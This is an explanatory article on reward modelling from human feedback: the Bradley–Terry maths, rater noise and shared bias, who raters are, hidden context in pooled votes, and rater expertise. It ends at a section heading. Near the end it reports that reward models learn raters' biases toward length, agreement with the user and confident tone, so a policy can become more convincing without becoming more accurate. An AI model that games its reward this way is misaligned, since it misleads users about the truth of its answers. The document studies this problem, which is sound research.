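# Reward modelling from human feedback: who the raters are, what they intend and what they know

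## How human judgements become a reward

Reward modelling from human feedback is a way to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for it. People judge a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It drew wide attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of a longer training process. Another part teaches a model to follow instructions, and a newer one rewards answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. RLHF deals mostly with qualities that a computer cannot check, such as style, tact, or whether an explanation helped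 the person who asked.

Developers now use AI models to make some of the judgements. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest systems, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. When people make the judgements, it matters who they are, how well they can judge, what they are trying to do, and whether they realise that a machine will learn from them.

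### From a comparison to a trained system

The procedure starts with a language model that already follows instructions. Developers give it a prompt and sample two or more answers, which a person then compares or scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more courteous. A developer cannot tell from the preference label alone which of these qualities led to the choice.

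Most developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Some interfaces offer an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", though developers commonly reduce the response to A or B before training. Developers also try to sample the answers from the model in training or a closely related one, since each model family has its own tendencies and a reward learned from another family's outputs may not account for them.

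Developers then use the human judgements to train a reward model, which can give any output a score. They usually start with a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They adjust the model until it tends to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. It can then score answers that no person has read, so the opinions of a modest number of people shape every reply a chatbot gives.

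The last step trains the policy, meaning the chatbot itself seen as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well because the reward model is wrong about it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and maximise

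average reward − τ × (distance from the starting policy).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets how large the penalty is for a given distance. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/τ). When τ is small, even slight differences in reward change the chatbot's behaviour a great deal.

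Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. As Liu and colleagues show, it relies on the same assumed link between rewards and choices, so mistakes in the choices also affect the policy.

### The formula that turns choices into numbers

The link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

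P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

If answers A and B have the same score, the predicted split between them is even. If A scores 1 point higher, it is predicted to get 73% of the choices, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95%. The predictions depend only on this difference, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. The scale therefore has no zero, and a developer can't tell from a score whether an answer was good in absolute terms or only the less wrong of two wrong answers.

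To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the comparisons. For a single pair that many people have judged, if a share p of them chose A, the best-fitting gap between A's reward and the other response's is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A real reward model pools evidence across many different pairs and only approximates this value. The fitting converts percentages into rewards without checking what produced the percentages.

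The plain formula also treats all raters as interchangeable, where a rater is anyone who knowingly judges a system's outputs, paid or not. Real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. The usual repair is a rationality parameter, β, for each rater:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(rA − rB))).

At β = 0, the rater chooses between the two answers at random. As β grows, the rater picks the higher-reward answer almost every time. One rater's choices reveal only the product of β and the reward gap between the answers, because a careful person who sees a small gap and a careless person who sees a large one can pick the higher-reward answer equally often. Telling these cases apart requires several raters who judge some of the same items. A single β per person is also crude, since someone reliable on cooking questions may be unreliable on tax law.

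### Random error and shared error

If A is better than B by a gap of 1, careful raters choose A 73% of the time. If half the raters instead answer at random, their votes split evenly, A's overall share drops to about 62%, and the inferred gap shrinks to 0.47. A still ranks above B, but by less than half the true gap. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. A true gap of 3 comes out at 0.98, and no inferred gap can exceed 1.10, because the random votes keep A's share below 75%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and allowed for random answers by assuming that a rater gives one 10% of the time.

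The unreliable half might all favour a confident tone, which B has and A lacks, rather than answer at random. If that tone is worth three points to them, they choose A only 12% of the time. The overall share for A falls to 43% and the inferred gap is −0.30, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

| Raters | Share choosing A | Inferred gap | Effect on the odds of A over B, with τ = 0.5 |
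|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 73% | 1.00 | multiplied by 7.4 |
| Half answer at random | 62% | 0.47 | multiplied by 2.6 |
| Half share a taste for confidence | 43% | −0.30 | multiplied by 0.55 |

A developer facing random error can collect more labels, or lower τ so that the policy responds more strongly to a weak signal. Neither helps against shared error, because more labels from the same people estimate the wrong number more precisely, and a lower τ pushes the policy further towards B.

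Experiments with artificial noise support the view that random labelling errors do little harm. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always marking the higher-reward answer as the winner. This changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend they had found with clean labels still held, with a slightly looser fit. They suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests the effect of replacing real labels with random ones. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. It fell close to chance, at 53%, only when every label was random. Accuracy dropped more on difficult chat and reasoning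 questions than on safety questions.

In the same experiments, shifting the labels consistently, as a badly calibrated rater might, hardly changed accuracy. So shared error is not always harmful. If raters all exaggerate how much better answer A is, they still rank A first. Shared error is harmful when it favours one kind of answer over another.

Real noise is also less uniform than noise that a researcher adds evenly across a dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that between a small share and nearly half of the labels in public preference datasets are noisy, and describes the noise as heavier on complex or ambiguous prompts. Averaging is therefore least effective on these prompts, which are also where developers most need guidance.

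A small bias shared by some raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. If a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to favour a soothing answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the inferred reward gap is 0.12. With τ at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the soothing answer by about 3.3 on every prompt of that type. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured such an effect in real preference data, but the arithmetic holds for any shared bias. They also calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group correlate at just 0.1, the raters provide only as much statistical information as about 48 independent people.

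Some evidence from real raters suggests that inconsistent ratings skew results in a particular direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the least consistent raters from existing datasets. This flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some flips would happen by chance on closely divided prompts, and random answers alone can drag an average towards the middle of the scale. But random answers pull a majority towards an even split and should rarely reverse it, so flips on nearly one prompt in five are hard to explain as harmless random error. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that disagreement is mostly random error only when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Those conditions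 plausibly hold when raters judge clear differences in quality, but often fail on contested questions of value.

A rater's answer can be called an error only relative to a standard, and developers rarely state theirs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who give evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. A rater who marks a rude joke as acceptable is mistaken if the job is to apply a company policy against rude jokes. But if the job is to represent the public, that answer counts as a vote, and a developer who filters it out as noise discards part of the public's judgement.

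### Where the signal comes from

The raters described so far set out to judge, but much of the feedback that developers can collect comes from people doing something else. The person's intent and awareness help to sort the sources of feedback. Intent is what the person is trying to achieve by the act that becomes a training signal, and awareness is whether they know that the act will train a system.

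| Source | Intent | Awareness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | Follow the developer's instructions and earn the fee | Yes | A contractor picks the better of two chatbot answers |
| Expert | Apply professional knowledge | Yes | A programmer decides which of two pieces of code is correct |
| User with a thumb button | Praise or complain | Sometimes | A user presses thumbs down after getting a wrong date |
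| Passive user | Get something done | Not necessarily | A user keeps one of several generated images |

The image example is a real practice. Generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that the companies use people's selections to fine-tune their models. A user who selects a picture because they want it also gives the company a comparison.

Thumb buttons fall somewhere in between. A contractor must rate every item, whereas a user can choose whether to press the button. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that users therefore tend to press it for very good or very bad answers, and that developers have to decide how to interpret a missing rating. ChatGPT has also asked some users to choose between two answers shown side by side. Those users knew they were judging,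 but they had come for an answer and had reason to choose quickly.

Metz and colleagues classify feedback along nine dimensions, which include intent but not awareness of training. Their intent dimension covers feedback given unintentionally, as when a household robot reads its owner's grimace. A person can have either intent or awareness without the other. Someone who presses thumbs down to vent at the chatbot means to judge it but may not know that the press will be used for training. Another person may know that the company trains on conversations but ask about dinner without meaning to give feedback.

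### Reading any act as evidence

A comparison, a thumb and a saved picture look like different kinds of data. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to read them all. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who roughly favours options with higher reward. The probability of an act is proportional to

exp(β × reward of the behaviour that the act stands for),

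and the learner works backwards from the act to the rewards that would make it likely. To use the formula, a developer must supply the set of options the person was choosing from, a translation of each option into behaviour of the system (which they call grounding), and a value for β.

Comparisons are the simplest case. The options are the two answers on the screen, each stands for itself, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry with a rationality parameter. When a person can switch off a robot, the options are pressing the button, which stands for stopping there, and doing nothing, which stands for carrying on as planned. A press is therefore a comparison in which the person preferred stopping to continuing. Praise and punishment are harder to interpret. Studies of human trainers found that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues read a punishment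 as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. A thumbs down on a chatbot's answer may then reflect high expectations as much as a poor answer.

The approach lets a system learn from information that people "leak" without meaning to communicate anything, which makes it attractive to anyone with millions of passive users. Its weakness is that nobody observes which options the person was choosing between. A user who stops writing after an answer may have what they need and see no reason to ask again, or may have given up rather than try once more. Both cases leave the same record, but the inferred reward has the opposite sign depending on which options are assumed. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

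Knowing that a choice will be used for training also changes what a person is choosing between. Someone who keeps an image without thinking about training is choosing a picture for their current purpose. Someone who knows the choice will shape the generator may keep the image whose style they want to see more of, even if another would suit their current purpose better. A developer who uses the same formula to interpret both choices will misread at least one of them.

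## Who the raters are and whose judgement the reward encodes

A developer who hires raters avoids some of this guesswork, because the developer sets the options, writes the instructions and can ask a rater what a choice meant. But the developer also has to decide whom to hire and whose labels to keep, and those decisions shape the reward before training begins.

### Two early recipes

OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which both published detailed accounts of their methods in 2022, chose raters in nearly opposite ways. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), the contractors came through Upwork and Scale AI, two companies that supply online workers. The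 test mostly measured whether candidates judged as the researchers did. According to Coyne, the researchers compared candidates' rankings with their own, graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts, and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. After hiring, the researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not to human values in general. They also checked whether the model had merely learned the idiosyncrasies of the 40 labelers who trained it. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is reassuring, but the comparison was easy. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and the original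 labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it 85% of the time. People can agree on a difference that large and still disagree about abortion or swearing, and the paper left such cases to later work.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and picked the better reply, while for the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the worse one. The researchers selected workers who wrote sophisticated and varied dialogues, banned a few whose work was very poor, and did not filter for agreement. They hoped that a diverse crowd would give as much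 value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. However, about 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. Because the filtering was light, many labels reflect these workers' opinions rather than the researchers'.

### Rating work in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI's rating workforce was far larger than 40 people. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, uses leaked documents to describe one project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, which few users expect anyone to see. A contractor reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of that person's past use of the chatbot, and writes down what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers.

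According to one instruction guide, responses should give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person. Raters are therefore supposed to mark flattery down even if they enjoy it, so their labels on that point reflect OpenAI's judgement. But each rater still has to decide how much warmth is appropriate.

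Project Lily is one of several such projects. OpenAI has thousands of contractors, and some projects can include more than ten thousand, as Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Some contractors review others' work, partly to catch people who use a chatbot to do it. Several of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI and says it hires them for their expertise and judgement. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

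The labour market also affects who becomes a rater. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles four freelance journalists who took up the work. One took a job at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, after months of looking for an entry-level media post. She checked sources and flagged unnatural phrasing, and found more writers and humanities graduates than technologists among her colleagues. She earned more than journalism paid, while a freelancer in India, who was paid by the task and had to compete for assignments, earned less.

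Conditions can be worse than that. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers in the United States, median reported pay was $15 an hour. About 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. The union campaigns on behalf of these workers, and the survey covers data work besides rating chatbots, so its percentages may not hold for Project Lily. Still, raters are people who needed the money, had the time and passed the test, so they are not a random sample of the public.

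### What counts as a good rater

Whether that matters depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne gives three accounts of a rating: as an extension of the designers' judgement, as evidence, or as an exercise of public authority. Each implies a different way to hire and check raters. Ratings used as evidence can help establish either a fact about the world or what a community thinks.

| What a rating is | Whom to hire | Test of a good rater | What disagreement means |
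|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Matches labels written by the designers | A mistake to correct |
| Evidence about the world | People who know the subject | Has relevant knowledge and tends to agree with other competent raters | Somebody is probably wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Reports or reflects those views faithfully, even when they differ from the designers' | Part of the answer, to be kept as a percentage |
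| Authority of the public | A random, representative sample | Came through a fair selection, whatever the answer | A dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

OpenAI's 75% agreement cut-off suits raters who extend the designers' judgement, but not raters who represent the public. Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 recipe under extension and Anthropic's under evidence, but finds that neither project kept to one account. OpenAI also asked candidates how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which is a question about their knowledge and so fits evidence. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which allowed the researchers' views to influence the ratings, as in extension. Project Lily looks mostly like extension because it had a company guide and a layer of reviewers, although Mercor's talk of expertise and judgement belongs under evidence.

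Raters often have to guess which role they have because their instructions don't specify it. In 2022, OpenAI told its labelers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One conscientious rater could apply company policy, another could follow personal conviction, and a third could guess at public opinion. Their labels would differ even if all three saw the same merits in the answer. Coyne suggests this may explain some of the low agreement in published datasets, though nobody has measured how much.

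Confusion about the raters' role can also hide who is responsible. A company might remove raters who disagree with it, then advertise that ordinary people decided how its chatbot behaves. Coyne warns that blame for a harmful output could then appear to shift to the raters, even though the company had kept control.

### How much groups of raters differ

The choice of raters makes much difference to the reward only if people judge chatbots differently, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to test in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, and then held up to six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values, and two on something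 controversial. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what a good answer was, so the scores reflect the raters' own standards, along with some inconsistency within each rater.

The participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating each between 86 and 89 on average on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how important it was for a chatbot to align with their values varied widely, with an average of 54.

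Their rankings of the models also varied by location. PaLM 2, a Google model, ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. LLaMA 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the best of the top ten models often differed even between random samples of 100 participants. But different conversation topics do not explain all of it, because Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people who had asked almost the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists.

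To see who loses when one group chooses for everyone, Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels that each picked a favourite model, then checked how other people had rated it. All-male panels picked models that suited the US sample as a whole less well than those picked by mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels picked models that raised the average rating across the whole US sample but left non-white participants worse off, so a developer who looked only at the average would have counted this as an improvement. Even the most popular model was the US participants' first choice only 45% of the time.

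PRISM's participants marked down refusals heavily, and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" less heavily. Project Lily's instructions against presenting ChatGPT as a person therefore partly conflict with what raters prefer when they have no guidelines. PRISM is a limited guide to the present because its models date from 2023 and answered in 50 words or fewer, and its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

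Later studies disagree about how much demographic groups differ. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared groups with a statistical model that adjusted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive than white participants did, and people in their fifties found them 41% less helpful than younger people did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they can't be read directly as points on the rating scale.

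In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, raters made about 23,000 judgements about which of two actions was preferable in a described situation, and every recorded demographic group favoured actions that showed a given trait at a similar rate. But most of the raters lived in the United States or Britain, and similar averages can hide disagreement, because two groups may choose the cautious action equally often but in different situations. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) also reports no statistically significant effect of location, language or experience on the preference for safer responses. However, it had only 57 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Its estimates for individual language groups ranged from 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the safer response to 40% more likely.

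Differences between demographic groups of raters seem clearest on tone, offence and contested topics, and weaker on broad choices about safe or decent behaviour. Members of the same group also disagree with each other, so a developer can fill every demographic quota and still miss those disagreements.

### What a pooled vote leaves out

Recruiting more varied raters does not by itself give each view its due weight, because the reward model's input does not identify who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is absent from that input. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback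 trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled choices ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can assign any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, but the result shows which ranking the method targets. That ranking depends on how many raters prefer each answer and ignores how strongly they prefer it.

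Suppose that 100 raters compare two toasts for an office party. Toast A includes a joke about a colleague's religion, and toast B is identical without the joke. Sixty raters find A slightly funnier, a benefit of 1 point each. The other 40 find it insulting, at a cost of 10 points each. On average, A is worse by

(60 × 1 − 40 × 10) / 100 = −3.4 points.

If everyone votes for the toast they prefer, A wins 60% of the votes, and the fitted reward gap is log(60/40) = 0.41 in A's favour. With τ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by 2.25, so a chatbot that initially gave each toast half the time now gives A 69% of the time. The data would be the same if the 40% who voted against A had objected ten times as strongly.

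A reward model can recover some of the lost information about how strongly raters feel if they choose less consistently when they care little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with a 1-point preference picks the favoured answer only 73% of the time, while a rater with a 10-point objection to an answer almost always rejects it.

| How raters choose | Cost to each objector | Average value of A relative to B | Share choosing A | Fitted gap |
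|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always their preference | 3 | −0.6 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Always their preference | 10 | −3.4 | 60% | 0.41 |
| By the Bradley–Terry formula | 3 | −0.6 | 46% | −0.17 |
| By the Bradley–Terry formula | 10 | −3.4 | 44% | −0.25 |

Raters' inconsistency is enough to reverse the result here, but the vote soon stops reflecting how strongly the objectors feel. When their objection grows from 3 points to 10, the average harm rises almost sixfold, while the vote moves by two percentage points. The reversal also depends on the majority being inconsistent. A rater with a mild but steady dislike of jokes or long answers votes as consistently as someone who has been insulted.

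The other answers in the dataset also affect the scores. If the developer also samples toast C, a clumsy speech with no joke, the 60 rank the toasts A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. If everyone votes consistently, A gets 60% of the votes against each rival, for an average of 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. B now scores higher than A, although nobody has changed their mind about either toast, because the developer happened to sample a bad third answer that let the objectors show how low they ranked A.

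Pooling ranks answers by their average value when the hidden differences between raters are distributed the same way around every answer, as random error roughly is. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only pairwise choices can always recover the average, so the developer needs other information, such as ratings of how strong each preference is. PRISM's sliders collect such ratings, but one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60. Weighting preferences by strength also rewards exaggeration, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters can also sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count.

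Hidden context can also come from combining labels that reward different goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. The reward model was not given which goal each label reflected. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of that range, which penalises answers that score very badly under some of the labels. The rate fell to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had earlier found that larger reward models handle mixed labels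 better, so the problem may shrink with scale when the prompt shows which goal applies. This would not help when the hidden context is a fact about the rater that the prompt cannot show, such as whether they are religious.

### Contested choices that look unanimous

Most public datasets keep only one label per comparison, so these conflicts aren't visible in them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels for two of these datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside pairs where raters had only slight preferences, the researchers found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

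Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten kinds. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
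| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples, so the percentages are rough. Even so, mistakes account for a minority of the disagreements. More careful rating would not resolve disagreements about how long an answer should be. Better task design could help with ambiguous requests. Having raters write down what the user wants, as in Project Lily, at least shows how each one understood the request.

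The Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement between raters as a smaller reward gap, but developers often discard that information by keeping only the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model this way on MultiPref and tested it on new examples. On average, the model gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning when no rater had opposed the majority, 80% when at least one had, and 82% when raters on both sides had felt strongly.

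Training on every individual label lowered the model's average confidence to 67% for agreed pairs and 66% for contested ones, so it still couldn't tell them apart. On HelpSteer2, average confidence was slightly higher for agreed pairs (72%) than for contested ones (68%). A policy trained on such rewards learns to take one side of a dispute about as firmly as it learns to avoid a plain mistake. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on all the labels to predict a spread of scores for each answer. It separated agreed pairs from contested ones better than ordinary reward models did, by 0.16 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

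### One standard or several

Averaging does little harm in many of these disputes. A reader who wanted a shorter answer can skim a long one or ask for a summary. On questions of fact, such as the safe dose of a medicine, a developer should want one correct standard and discard mistaken votes. Coyne supports letting the designers set the standard on other matters, especially style, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product talks, and because people can more easily hold the company to account if it has not handed the decision to an anonymous crowd. A single standard also protects users from one another. Kirk and colleagues point out that some people want chatbots to argue for their side of a political dispute, while others want neutrality. They add that some want humanlike chatbots despite evidence of harm.

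The case against a single standard is strongest when the question is about values and the people overruled lose a great deal. Coyne calls this danger majoritarian collapse, in which a developer removes unusual raters, averages out the rest, and ends up ignoring a minority whose views had a moral claim to be heard. The toast and the Pell Grant are both examples. A separate objection is that a few designers' choice about how a chatbot discusses elections, even a wise one, lacks legitimacy because it affects hundreds of millions of people without the public's consent.

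Coyne recommends splitting the work by type of question. Designers would set the tone, experts would check facts, a sample of the community would report what it finds offensive, and a representative panel would decide how to handle political controversy. This seems better than asking one pool of contractors to make all four judgements under the label "harmless". It costs more, and a developer still has to decide how to weigh tone against offence when the scores conflict. Coyne replies that a single reward already contains such a weighting, even if nobody chose it.

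## What experts and non-experts can judge

Coyne proposes sending factual questions to experts. To do this, a developer has to know who is an expert on what, but requests to a chatbot rarely fall neatly into one field. If someone hurt at work asks for advice, a doctor may need to check one sentence of the answer and an employment lawyer the next.

### Reliability depends on the rater and the question

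Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave this difficulty its name and a formula. They define expertise as how reliably a person can assess an output by the person's own standards. The rationality parameter β usually takes one value per rater. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let it change with the pair being compared:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(A, B) × (rA − rB))).

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by a gap of 1. A nurse with a β of 3 on wound care picks the better answer 95% of the time. On pension tax, the same nurse might have a β of 0.3 and pick the better answer 57% of the time. The expertise problem is that the learning algorithm has to infer from the choices alone which raters to trust on which pairs.

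To measure how much ignoring the problem hurts performance, they simulated four teachers with different specialities. The teachers compared clips of two simulated machines, one learning to balance a pole on a cart and the other learning to walk. Each teacher's β was highest for one kind of clip and decreased for clips less like it. The table gives the average final score over five runs, out of 1,000.

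| Teacher | Pairs shown | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | Those the reward model was unsure about | 396 | 259 |
| Most expert on the pair | Those the reward model was unsure about | 756 | 890 |
| Most expert on the pair | Two similar clips | 580 | 950 |
| Most expert on the pair | A mix of both criteria | 794 | 939 |

Picking teachers at random and treating their answers as if they came from one person ruined performance on the walking task. On the pole-balancing task, scores varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain.

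The choice of pairs matters because some comparisons require expertise in more than one field. If one answer treats a work injury as a medical matter and the other as a legal one, a doctor can assess the first and a lawyer the second, but neither can reliably compare them. Pairing similar answers or clips avoids this problem, but in pole balancing it lowered the score, possibly because the clips were often too alike for the learner to gain much from the comparison.

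In the successful runs, the algorithm read each teacher's β directly from the simulation. With real people, a developer has to estimate β before weighting their ratings by expertise. Unlike many real groups, the simulated teachers also all wanted the same thing. Outside their speciality they simply guessed, whereas real people who can't check an answer often rely on some other cue.

### What people go by when they cannot check

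In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) generated answers that varied in assertiveness and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers.

Reward models can learn raters' mistakes. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to whether it agrees with the user, than to whether it is correct. The paper attributes much of this to raters' knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases.

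Raters with only a slight preference for a confident tone can still choose the less accurate answer if they can't fully check the facts. Suppose everyone values accuracy and slightly prefers a confident tone. Answer A is more accurate, which is worth 2 points, and B is more confident, which is worth 1. A rater who can check the facts sees a net gap of 1 in A's favour and picks A 73% of the time. A rater who can detect only a quarter of the difference in accuracy sees a gap of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and picks A 38% of the time. Someone who can't detect it at all picks A 27% of the time. All three have the same preferences, but tone has more influence on the choices of raters who know less. Because their errors all favour the confident answer, a policy trained on their choices can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

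*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match what the rater values. In a test with raters who were likely unreliable, the adjusted formula produced reward models that gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy. To use it, the developer still needs a reasonable idea of what the raters know.

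Non-experts can judge answers to easier questions well even in a hurry. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) gave online workers one to two minutes to answer an everyday request and, in separate tasks, 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped wood. A worker who later compared this with a model's answer chose the model's, which correctly described a machine-learning method built from decision trees. The trained models' results suggested that the quick comparisons were fairly reliable overall. People can often recognise the better of two answers even if they couldn't have written it, provided they can see the difference.

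### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

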